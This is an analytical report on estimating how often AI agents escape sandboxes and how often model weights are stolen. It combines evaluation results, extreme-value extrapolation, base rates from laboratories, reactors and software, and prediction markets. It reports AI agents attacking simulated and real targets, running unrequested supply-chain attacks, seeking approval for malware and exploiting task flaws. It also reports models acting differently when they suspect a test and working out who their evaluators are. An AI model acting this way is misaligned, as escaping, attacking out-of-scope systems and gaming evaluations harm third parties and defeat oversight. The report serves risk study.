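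Anthropic's third simulation copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face and included deliberately simple weaknesses. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated company. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks, a habit called reward hacking, attacked in 38% of runs, with an interval of about 26% to 52%. That interval implies about 50 runs. If each ordinary model had as many, its true attack rate could still be up to 6%. The difference between the ordinary models and the specially trained version is clearer evidence, and it suggests that training can change a model's tendency to attack even when its skills stay much the same. A developer that changes its training should therefore repeat these tests.

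### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

AISI has tested agents on the open internet as well as in simulations. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 live runs, or about 8%. The 95% interval is about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. In one of those 10 runs, Mythos 5 tried to get a real person to approve malware.

The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. He quotes AISI's explanation that the access was a deliberate part of the test, not the result of a sandbox escape. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The 10 runs are therefore cases of misused access and don't belong in a count of escapes.

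The 8% figure is closer to a usable failure rate than the results from tests with planted weaknesses, because every run had the same open access that a real deployment might have. An evaluator planning 50 similar runs with similar models could expect about four to involve unsanctioned actions. A company whose agents do routine tasks under filters could not use the figure to make such an estimate.

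Anthropic's review of 141,006 hacking tests gave a rate of one failed run in 23,500, nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's. Much of the difference is probably because all of AISI's runs had a live connection and only some of Anthropic's did. Anthropic also looked for serious intrusions, while AISI counted unsanctioned actions, which can be milder.

AISI tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, again without the developer's hacking filters. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack targets software that other systems depend on.

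If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. The 95% intervals would then be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. Astra would still very probably be the more dangerous model in this setting, but it would be unclear whether it attacks twice as often or ten times as often.

### Models that suspect a test

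All these results could mislead if models behave differently when they think they are in a test. Clubic reports that in Siren, the four recent models raised the possibility that they were being tested in their written reasoning in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The models that misused the bait least also suspected a test most often. Infobae reports that Anthropic cannot tell whether suspicion makes the models more careful or training produced both traits.

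The suspicion that recent models wrote down cannot account for their whole improvement over Mythos 5.1. Each recent model had an overall misuse rate of at most 1.6% and wrote down no suspicion in at least 33% of scenarios. Even if all its misuse occurred in those scenarios, its misuse rate there would be at most 1.6% / 0.33, or about 5%, which is still well below the 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

But models do not always write down their suspicions. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's researchers found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that it suspected a test, without writing so, in about 29% of transcripts. If Sonnet 5.5 had unwritten suspicions in 29% of scenarios, on top of the 67% in which it wrote them down, only 4% would be free of suspicion. By the same calculation, the misuse rate in those scenarios could then be as high as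 40%, so the result would no longer be reassuring.

Suspicion that a situation is fake can also make a model behave worse in a test. In the simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 caused severe harm only when it believed at least part of the situation was fake. In 76% of those runs it thought the entire environment was simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Anthropic thinks this belief, which is correct in a simulation, makes harmful actions more likely. According to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты*, O'Rahilly said other experiments suggested that Claude may respect limits better when it believes a situation is real.

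A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. A forecaster who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't tell whether to adjust a test result up or down. Comparing runs where the model suspected a test with runs where it didn't helps somewhat, but the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways too. A better experiment would vary only the signs that a situation is artificial and measure how the failure rate changes.

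Hiding a test from the agent being tested is difficult. AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and took steps to conceal who was running it. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

### Why a test result is not a base rate

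Suppose a model leaves its sandbox in 25% of tests where the sandbox has an easy weakness and something tempting lies outside. If one real run in 1,000 offers the same conditions, the model should leave in about one real run in 4,000. If only one in 100,000 does, the rate falls to about one in 400,000. A developer cannot work out from the test result alone which rate to expect. According to Infobae, Anthropic itself warns that Siren's figures do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in real use.

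Besides containing the weakness, many of these tests gave a model without safeguards a task it could not complete honestly. Anthropic acknowledges it does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in practice. Both are probably uncommon in office work, but impossible tasks were common in ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Developers have published little about how often real sandboxes have weaknesses. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests but did not report how many misconfigurations models had used or how many environments it searched. The weaknesses in Siren were designed to be easy to find, so applying its rates to obscure flaws would overstate the risk.

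Training records can give a base rate directly because they cover situations that nobody designed to tempt the model. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, or about one in every five attempts. These are base rates for training with that model, but they count only the episodes in which Anthropic detected the behaviour.

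A developer can use test results to compare models without knowing how common weaknesses are. In Siren, misuse was 16 to 43 times less frequent for the recent models than for Mythos 5. If a recent model would encounter the same weaknesses and temptations as Mythos 5, a developer who switched to it could expect a similar fall in real misuse. This assumes that the improvement carries over from the test, which is uncertain because suspicion of being tested may explain part of it.

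### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Tests with a few thousand prompts can miss behaviour that appears once in a million uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating such risks from smaller samples. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements.

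The method starts from the fact that some prompts are more likely than others to produce a given behaviour. A model might respond badly to one prompt half the time and to another once in a billion attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, *p*. Counting bad responses after trying each prompt once would miss nearly all the differences between prompts with a very small *p*. The method instead works as follows:

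1. Estimate *p* for each prompt in a random sample. If the behaviour consists of a specific text, researchers can calculate its probability from the model's own probabilities for each successive word. For other behaviours they have to sample many responses.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the prompts with the highest scores. For these, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above *ψ* tends to fall along a straight line, −*kψ* + *b*.
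4. Extend the line to a larger number of prompts, *n*. The riskiest of *n* prompts should lie near the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds.

Solving for that score gives

−ln *p*<sub>max</sub> ≈ *C* × *n*<sup>−1/*k*</sup>,

where *p*<sub>max</sub> is the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt and *C* is a constant that depends on *b* and *k*. Each tenfold increase in prompts therefore multiplies −ln *p*<sub>max</sub> by the same factor. In the invented example below, the factor is two thirds.

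| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure. But among a million prompts, at least one would probably produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts. The same fitted line also gives the share of prompts above any chosen level of risk, and the chance of at least one failure across all the prompts.

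Small errors in the slope cause larger errors in the forecast the further it extends. The riskiest of a million prompts would produce the behaviour once in 340 attempts if the factor were three quarters instead of two thirds, and once in 20 if it were three fifths.

#### What the researchers checked

Jones and colleagues made forecasts from small sets of queries and compared them with results from much larger sets. They found that the method could predict the emergence of several undesirable behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions, over up to 1,000 times as many queries. On this evidence, a test of 1,000 queries could support a forecast for at most about a million queries, not ten billion.

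Their work concerned responses to queries, and applying it to containment would require extending it to long agent runs. An escape may take thousands of actions, and an agent can reach the same result in many ways, so researchers cannot calculate the probability of an escape from the wording of one response. They could repeat the whole run, but measuring a one-in-a-million chance this way would take millions of runs for a single scenario.

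Replaying only the important decisions would take less compute. Anthropic did this with several models at points just before the original models took harmful actions. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay of the Mythos 5 incident, but almost always went ahead in replays of the internal research model's incident. One model can therefore have very different elicitation probabilities in two situations that a person would consider similar. Anthropic cautions that these replays may not predict behaviour in a complete run, because the model takes only one turn and inherits the history of another model's actions.

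#### Where the extrapolation fails

The forecast applies only if future prompts come from the same mix as the sample. Siren's scenarios are deliberate traps and do not represent ordinary work, so extending their results to a million uses would not estimate the risk of ordinary use. To estimate that, a developer would need a random sample of real tasks, and a new sample whenever customers began using its agents differently.

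The fitted line can also miss rare configurations that make escape likely. Suppose one task in 100,000 happens to give an agent administrator access, and agents with that access nearly always leave the sandbox. A sample of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of including such a task. Without one, the results could fit a straight line perfectly and still not reveal the risk. Searching directly for unusual configurations would be a better way to find it than extending the line.

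If models behave differently in tests, every measured probability may be wrong in the same direction, and testing more prompts will not correct the error. The probabilities can also change during a run if agents communicate. In the attack on Hugging Face, most agents joined only after one had succeeded, which a forecast based on agents working alone could not have predicted.

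## Borrowing rates from other fields

The AI record is often too short to supply a base rate, and tests with planted weaknesses can't supply one. A forecaster can instead start with the rate from a field with a longer record and revise it as AI evidence comes in. Biology laboratories, nuclear power plants, large technology companies and the makers of virtual machines and containers all have records that go back at least a decade. None of these fields matches AI containment closely, so the forecaster has to judge whether each field's differences make its rate too high or too low.

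### What makes a field comparable

Attackers choose weak targets and change their methods when defences improve, so a theft rate can rise suddenly, while an accident rate usually changes slowly. An industry that cannot undo its losses has more reason to spend on prevention. Compulsory reporting makes a record more complete. An AI agent may search for a way out of its sandbox, which few other contained things do.

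| Record | Intelligent attacker? | Can people undo the loss? | Compulsory reporting? | Does the contained thing search for a way out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology laboratories | Rarely | Sometimes, if they act before an infection spreads | Yes, for the most dangerous pathogens in the US | No |
| Nuclear power plants | Not in the severe accidents so far | No | Yes, in most countries | No |
| Source code | Yes | No | Only in some cases | No |
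| Virtual machines and containers | Yes | They can repair the flaw but not recall stolen data | Mostly not | Yes, if hostile code is inside |
| *AI model weights* | Yes | No | Only in some cases | Only in self-exfiltration |
| *AI sandboxes* | Sometimes the agent itself | Sometimes | Only in some cases | Sometimes |

Source code theft is the closest match for weight theft, and escapes from virtual machines and containers are the closest match for sandbox escapes. Laboratories and nuclear plants are weaker matches, but people have studied their records for longer and debated them in more detail.

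### Accidents in biology laboratories

Laboratories work at biosafety levels from 1 to 4. Level 3 (BSL-3) laboratories handle pathogens that can cause serious disease when inhaled. The United States also regulates who may hold the pathogens and toxins on its list of "select agents", which could severely threaten public health or agriculture.

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) uses the select-agent record to estimate how often BSL-3 workers become infected. It reports four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or at least 0.2% per laboratory per year. With only four events, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.5%. The true BSL-3 rate is probably higher, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, for which separate figures were not public.

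Their second source was a US research institute, where three workers became infected in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. The four select-agent infections in 70,000 person-years of access give a rate about 170 times lower. One reason for the gap is that the 70,000 person-years include everyone with permission to enter, however rarely they enter, while the institute counted hours of actual work. A developer that divides by the number of employees with permission to read its weights could make the same mistake.

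#### How the definition changes the rate

Laboratories filed 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). Eleven of the reports described an infected worker, and none of those infections killed anyone or spread to another person.

| What counts as a failure | Number, 2004–2010 | Rate per laboratory-year |
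|---|---|---|
| A reported release | 639 | 31% |
| An infected worker | 11 | 0.5% |
| An infected worker in a BSL-3 laboratory | 4 | At least 0.2% |
| Spread from an infected worker to someone else | 0 | 95% upper bound of 0.15% |

The first rate is so high because the US Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of Theft, Loss, or Release of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) counts any occupational exposure as a release, even if nobody falls ill. A developer that counts every agent that gets past its first barrier uses a similarly broad definition. A developer's rate is not comparable with the 31% if it counts only break-ins at other organisations.

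That 31% may also be too high, because some reports come from places not counted in the denominator. An official report to Congress, reproduced in Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs*, gives 193 releases for 2018, only 66 of them from laboratories registered to hold select agents. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and received 273 release reports, none of which involved illness, death or transmission. That is 1.2 reports per registered organisation, but if those organisations filed the same share of reports as in 2018, the correct figure is about 0.4.

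Reporting habits have changed too. The US Departments of Health and Agriculture (HHS and USDA) received 83 reports of thefts, losses or releases from February 2003 to the end of 2006, and confirmed only five releases. The total for 2004 to 2010 was 639 releases, so at least 556 must date from 2007 to 2010. The yearly number of reports therefore rose more than sixfold. Laboratories are unlikely to have become six times as dangerous in so short a time, and much of the rise probably reflects better reporting or a broader idea of what to report.

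#### Accidents missing from the record

Reporting for select agents is probably fairly complete because the rules are strict and the FBI helps enforce them, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (2019). The same document describes sporadic past reporting to the US National Institutes of Health, which oversees laboratories that work with modified DNA. Even the strict rules for select agents apply only after someone discovers a release.

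In *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Manheim and Lewis (2022) combined official records, press reports and earlier lists, and found 71 incidents. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of them, or 4%. Manheim and Lewis still consider their list an underestimate. The list can show how much other records miss, but it can't supply a rate because it includes deliberate attacks as well as accidents and doesn't measure how much pathogen work was done.

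The select-agent programme recorded no thefts in 2024, but some could have gone unnoticed. Manheim and Lewis note that the researcher whom investigators held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters had taken a sample from his own laboratory and grown more from it. Taking a tiny sample of a living organism, like copying a file, may leave the original apparently untouched.

Lists of known leaks are also misleading about severity. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) lists 70 accidental leaks since 1901, 80% of which caused cases in the community. In the US reports for 2004 to 2010, none of the 11 infections spread. This is probably because leaks that cause outbreaks are more likely to be noticed, so they are overrepresented in historical lists. Press coverage of AI incidents probably has the same bias.

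Laboratory accidents can have similar causes to open paths in AI containment. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) cites a study of 309 laboratory incidents, 69% of which involved procedural errors by staff. Because pathogens do not search for a way out, laboratory rates are a better guide to how often people make mistakes in careful organisations than to how often thieves or agents defeat a working barrier.

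#### Claims to be safer than average

Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose experiments Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted to pause, objected that the average did not apply to his laboratory. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he started from the same US data but counted only viral infections, of which there were none. He then lowered the rate to account for each of his laboratory's precautions.

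| Step | Chance of infection per person per year |
|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | Below 14 in a million |
| Better equipment, training and procedures, assumed to cut the risk tenfold | Below 1.4 in a million |
| Vaccination, 65% effective | Below 0.5 in a million |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure, 80% effective | Below 0.1 in a million |

Fouchier expected less than one infection in a million years with ten people working in the laboratory. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, compared this rate of one in a million per year with the rate from the US data, two in a thousand, which is 2,000 times higher. Fouchier's different starting point accounts for a factor of about 14, and his reductions account for the remaining factor of about 140.

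In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby called the tenfold reduction arbitrary. They noted that zero infections in *n* years give an upper bound of 3/*n*, not 1/*n*, and that Fouchier had left bacterial infections out of the numerator while keeping bacterial laboratories in the denominator. The existing rate already reflected vaccines and drugs at many laboratories, so lowering it to account for them counted their benefit twice. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had also sent out dangerous material that they believed was harmless or uncontaminated, and precautions inside the first laboratory could not protect people in the laboratories that received it.

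Lipsitch and Inglesby made the stronger statistical argument, but Fouchier was right that a laboratory with extra protection should be safer than average. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessor should take some account of this, but it is hard to decide how much. A developer that claims its sandbox is ten times safer than average needs evidence for that factor of ten. It also needs to consider whether one mistake could defeat several precautions at once, as when staff do not know they are handling something dangerous.

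Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, found that the rival estimates were nearly impossible to compare, because some were per laboratory and others per worker, and some were single numbers while others were ranges. Fouchier dismissed the CDC errors as evidence because they had caused no known infections or had happened in other kinds of laboratory, while his critics saw them as proof that procedures fail.

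### Severe nuclear accidents

Commercial nuclear reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The best-known severe accidents are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but the number of failures depends on how failure is defined.

| Events counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a very large release of radiation | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
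| Accidents in which a core melted or was destroyed | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors whose cores melted or were destroyed | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus four smaller or partial melts | 9 | 1 in 2,200 |

Three Mile Island is missing from the first row because it released little radiation. Fukushima counts as one accident in the second row and three reactors in the third, because one tsunami disabled the cooling of all three. The last row adds Fermi 1 in the United States, Lucens in Switzerland and two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France. Some people leave out such cases because the damage was limited or the reactor was an early design. Others reply that excluding designs after they fail makes the remaining ones look safer than anyone had reason to expect at the time.

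The number of damaged reactors is the better numerator for an insurer of one plant, but someone forecasting when the next accident will occur should count Fukushima once. Anthropic's case involves the same choice, between counting six failed runs and counting one misunderstanding.

In 1975, a study for the US nuclear regulator estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Meltdowns worldwide have been three to five times as frequent, depending on whether one counts accidents or the reactors that melted, although the study considered only American designs. Such calculations include only the failures engineers have thought of, so forecasters should expect an AI developer's own estimate of containment failure to be somewhat too low.

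Undercounting is less of a problem for the largest nuclear accidents, because radiation crosses borders. A Swedish plant detected the fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Smaller accidents are easier to hide, and Soviet authorities kept quiet about one that damaged fuel at the Leningrad plant in 1975.

The nuclear rate is a poor starting estimate for weight theft or sandbox escapes, because no attacker caused these accidents and nothing inside a reactor tries to escape. It is more useful for checking ambitious safety claims. A developer that claims less than one severe failure in 10,000 years is claiming to do better than an industry with decades of experience, strict regulation and no opponent.

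### Thefts of source code

Like model weights, source code is valuable, easy to copy and impossible to recall. A rough count for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft from 2010 to 2025 covers 80 company-years and includes six well-known cases:

- **Google, 2010:** the company disclosed that intruders had stolen intellectual property, and press reports said they had reached source code.
- **Apple, 2018:** someone published code for the program that starts the iPhone.
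- **Microsoft, 2021:** the company said that the intruders behind the SolarWinds attack had downloaded some of its code.
- **Amazon, 2021:** someone published code from its subsidiary Twitch.
- **Microsoft, 2022:** a criminal group published parts of its code.
- **Microsoft, 2024:** the company said that Russian state hackers had gained access to some of its code repositories.

Six cases in 80 company-years give a rate of 7.5% per company per year. Adding two insider thefts of comparable secrets, by Linwei Ding at Google and by Anthony Levandowski at Google's self-driving car project, raises the rate to 10%. It is arguable whether the 2024 case counts, because someone can gain access to code without copying it.

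The true number is probably higher. Google said in 2010 that the same attackers had targeted at least 20 other large companies, few of which described what they had lost. Since late 2023, companies listed in the US have had to disclose cyber incidents they consider material, but they can still keep quiet about thefts they consider minor.

Other differences suggest a lower rate for weights. Thousands of engineers need to work with source code every day, while far fewer need a complete copy of a model. Most of the six cases also involved only part of a company's code. A fragment of source code can be useful to a thief, but even most of a model is of little use without the rest. If only the Twitch leak is comparable to losing a whole model, the rate falls to one in 80, or about 1.3%. But frontier weights may attract more determined thieves than most source code does. These adjustments are too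 uncertain to combine into one precise correction.

### Flaws in virtual machines and containers

Records of software flaws are relatively detailed, because researchers gain credit and sometimes prize money for reporting them. Docker and many other systems use a program called runc to start containers. At least five times between 2016 and 2025, or about once every two years, runc's developers disclosed flaws that could let code escape from a container. One of those disclosures covered three flaws, so the total number of flaws is at least seven.

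Exposure here is measured in years of one widely used program, not in runs or developer-years. The rate measures how often a new escape route becomes public, not how often anyone used one. Companies start huge numbers of containers, but nobody publishes how many attackers have escaped from them.

Flaws can also go undisclosed for years. In 2015 researchers disclosed VENOM, a flaw in virtual machine software that had been in the code since 2004. If one flaw in a program is disclosed every two years on average, and each has been present for an average of four years by then, the program contains about two undisclosed flaws at any time. Attackers may know about some of them. In March 2025, VMware's owner, Broadcom, warned that attackers were already using flaws that could let them get from a virtual machine to its host.

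Even a fully updated sandbox may therefore have a way out. The risk depends on whether an agent can find and use it, which the disclosure record does not show. The record also covers only part of the barrier. OpenAI's agents first got out through a package server, so a rate based on containers alone would have missed their route.

Virtualization is the only one of the four fields in which the contained thing may search for a way out, because an attacker can rent a virtual machine and run hostile code inside it. But human attackers have limited time, while a developer can start thousands of AI agents at once. If those agents search more widely than people did, the past rate of discovering escapes may be too low an estimate for AI.

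### Turning a borrowed rate into a prior

A borrowed rate can become a gamma prior, worth roughly *a* failures in *b* years, in three steps:

1. Choose the borrowed mean, *m*, and make any adjustment explicit.
2. Choose its weight, *b*, as the number of developer-years of direct evidence that it deserves. Then *a* = *m* × *b*.
3. After *x* failures in *t* developer-years, the new estimate is (*a* + *x*) / (*b* + *t*).

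The source-code record gives a mean of 7.5%. The prior has a weight of 80 and an *a* of 6 if each company-year counts as a full developer-year, or a weight of 10 and an *a* of 0.75 if it counts as only an eighth of one. The table shows the results of updating both priors on 15 developer-years without a known theft, assuming as before that five companies hold frontier weights next year.

| | Weight of 10 developer-years | Weight of 80 developer-years |
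|---|---|---|
| Rate before the AI record | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 95% range before the AI record | Under 0.1% to about 31% | About 3% to 15% |
| Rate after 15 years without a theft | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| Chance of at least one theft next year | 13% | 26% |
| The same chance, had there been one theft | 27% | 30% |

The clean AI record lowers the lightly weighted rate by more than half, but barely changes the heavily weighted one. If a theft became known, the two forecasts would nearly agree.

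One way to choose the weight, *b*, is to decide how many developer-years without a theft should halve the estimate. The two numbers are equal because the estimated rate after *t* such years is *m* × *b* / (*b* + *t*). With a weight of 80, five developers would need 16 years without a theft to halve the forecaster's estimate, which seems too slow for an estimate based on comparing source code with model weights. Three of the six cases also came from Microsoft, so the rate clearly varies between companies, and 80 company-years of such data are weaker evidence about a new company than they would be if every company had the same rate. A weight nearer 10 is easier to defend.

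The choice of events and field can matter more than the weight. Counting only the Twitch leak, at the full weight of 80, gives a 5% chance of a theft next year instead of 26%. The laboratory rate of 0.2% gives 0.8% at the same weight, but it is the wrong rate for this forecast because it measures accidental infections rather than thefts.

#### When the weight is too small

A forecaster who distrusts the comparison might reduce its weight to a single developer-year and keep the mean at 7.5%. The chance of a theft next year would then fall to about 2%, which is a very confident forecast despite the intended caution about the evidence. With *a* at 0.075, the prior puts more than half its probability on rates below one theft in 10,000 developer-years. A small chance of very high rates keeps the mean at 7.5%, but the clean record then makes those high rates unlikely.

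A simple safeguard is to keep *a* at or above ½, its value in the Jeffreys prior. With a mean of 7.5%, this requires a weight of at least 6.7 developer-years and gives a chance of about 10%. If the forecaster finds that weight too high, it is better to drop the borrowed rate and use the Jeffreys prior, which gives 13%.

### Is AI too different to compare?

Many people would object that none of these fields has anything like a frontier AI agent. Unlike pathogens, reactors or stolen source code, AI agents read documentation, exchange messages about how to get out, and become more capable every few months. Fouchier made a similar complaint about estimates for his own field at a meeting in December 2014, where, according to Rozell, he said, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense".

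The objection is a good reason to distrust a precise borrowed rate, and some comparisons are bad enough to discard. But developers still need an estimate to decide how much to spend on security. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $10 billion, and a $100 million defence would halve the chance of one. The defence is worth buying if the chance of a theft without it is above 2%. A developer that declines to buy it on the grounds that nobody can know the risk is acting as if the chance were below 2%, without having to defend that number.

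Fouchier published his own estimate the following month. This let his critics see that most of the gap came from his assumed reductions and argue about each one, which they could not have done if he had refused to give a number.

Some differences between AI and other fields also raise the expected failure rate, while others lower it. An agent may search for a way out of its sandbox, which is a reason to expect more sandbox failures than the laboratory record suggests. Stealing a model can be harder than stealing source code if the model is too large to copy quickly, which is a reason to expect fewer thefts than the source-code record suggests. Someone who rejects every comparison because AI is unusual should therefore become less certain in both directions, and has no grounds for returning to a low estimate.

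## Combining the evidence into a forecast

Forecasters of weight theft also have to consider how capable the likely thieves are and how well developers can resist them. Developers publish little about either, so forecasters rely on experts, who have rated attackers and defences, answered polls and traded on prediction markets.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, for its 2024 report on protecting model weights. The report lists nine categories of attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, ranging from outdated software and exposed passwords to bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins. People have already used the vast majority of the 38 vectors against real systems.

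RAND also defined five classes of attacker and five matching security levels. A system at level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers of class 3 and below. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, summarises the classes as follows.

| Class | Attackers | Budget for one operation | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
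| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million | Months |
| 4 | State agencies, in a standard operation | Up to $10 million | A year |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion | Years |

According to Dean's summary, states carry out more than 100 class 4 operations a year worldwide. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against class 5 operations, and that developing the necessary measures might take five years.

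The experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score assumes that the most capable attacker in the class makes a single attempt against an average technology company with level 1 security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain, so a score of 4 does not mean an 80% chance of theft. The scores are useful for deciding which defences to build, but they do not give a yearly rate.

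The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, which are the attackers developers are least able to stop. Forecasts about states are therefore the least certain.

### What level have developers reached?

In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey guessed that most developers were between levels 2 and 3. He runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, and had worked on security at Anthropic. Dean put the leading US start-ups at level 2 at the end of 2024 and forecast level 3 for December 2026. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from 2026, also describes frontier companies as broadly at level 3.

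The newest report is consistent with these estimates. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The claim comes from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. The summary of *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both companies below level 3, a stronger claim than the one Reuters relayed. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that Anthropic accepts that it needs to invest more against advanced state attackers, while OpenAI points to its many layers of protection.

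Stated plans are weaker evidence than assessments. AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety practices, notes that Google DeepMind's framework recommends security between levels 2 and 4, depending on a model's capabilities, but does not commit the company to meeting those levels.

Dean's version of the levels includes a probability, which makes them easier to use in a forecast. A developer is at level 3 if it has a 95% chance of stopping a class 3 attacker from stealing its weights within two months. If five developers exactly meet this standard and each faces one such attempt a year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%. If each faces a new attempt every two months, it is about 79%. The forecaster still has to estimate the number of attempts, as well as the chance that a state attacker succeeds, which level 3 doesn't specify.

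### Polls and prediction markets

Dean reports a November 2024 poll at an AI security workshop in which 21 of 27 participants (78%) agreed that a state actor would "most likely" steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030. The 78% is the share who agreed, not the probability of theft. If "most likely" means more than 50%, their answer implies a chance of at least 13% a year.

Prediction markets and forecasting sites give probabilities, but their questions cover different events:

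- **An announced theft.** Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* resolves Yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and believes that the attacker stole the weights of one of its proprietary models. The attack must take place after the market opened, and the deadline is the end of 2026. The price was 41% on 9 May 2026.
- **Any theft or leak.** A question in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* asks whether the weights of any AI system from a frontier developer will be stolen or leaked before 2030. It showed a crowd median of 65% in December 2024, with six forecasters.
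- **A theft attributed to Russia.** Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a…* requires a sophisticated Russian attacker, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a model that took over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. The thief must obtain the complete weights or a copy from at least 70% of the way through training. A government or another source that meets the market's standards must name the Russian actor before 2030. The price was 50% in December 2025, after three people had traded.
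- **The Hugging Face incident.** Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* asks about confirmation that the agents exfiltrated any OpenAI weights. Fourteen forecasters put this at 7% in September 2026.

How a forecasting question resolves can depend on its wording. If an Anthropic employee walked out with the weights on a drive, the Metaculus question on thefts and leaks would resolve Yes, but the market on announced thefts might not, because it requires a cyberattack. That market also would not resolve Yes if the US government revealed a theft and the company said nothing. It would resolve Yes for the theft of a small, outdated proprietary model.

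#### Theft, detection and disclosure

The market on an announced theft combines three chances:

P(announced theft) = P(theft) × P(detection, if there is a theft) × P(disclosure, if the developer detects it).

If the chance of theft is 30% and the other two are 50% each, the market should trade at 7.5%. Someone who reads that price as the chance of theft would underestimate it by a factor of four.

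The actual price was far too high to need such a correction. At a constant rate, a 41% chance over the remaining 236 days of 2026 corresponds to a 56% chance over a full year, or about 0.2 announced thefts per developer-year for the four companies. At that rate, the chance of 15 developer-years without a known theft would have been about 5%. Unless the traders expected the risk to rise sharply, the price implied a rate near the highest one consistent with the clean record.

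Traders may have had little reason to correct the price. Manifold uses play money, and a single bet of 78 units moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. The account that placed the bet, which carries a robot symbol, had estimated the chance at 18%. Another such account estimated 25%, reasoning that someone would have to steal model weights specifically and the theft would have to be publicly announced. The 41% is also out of date. With less than four weeks of 2026 left and no announcement, the same rate now implies a chance of about 6%.

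To compare forecasts with different deadlines, a forecaster can convert a chance *P* over *T* years into a yearly chance of 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>1/*T*</sup>.

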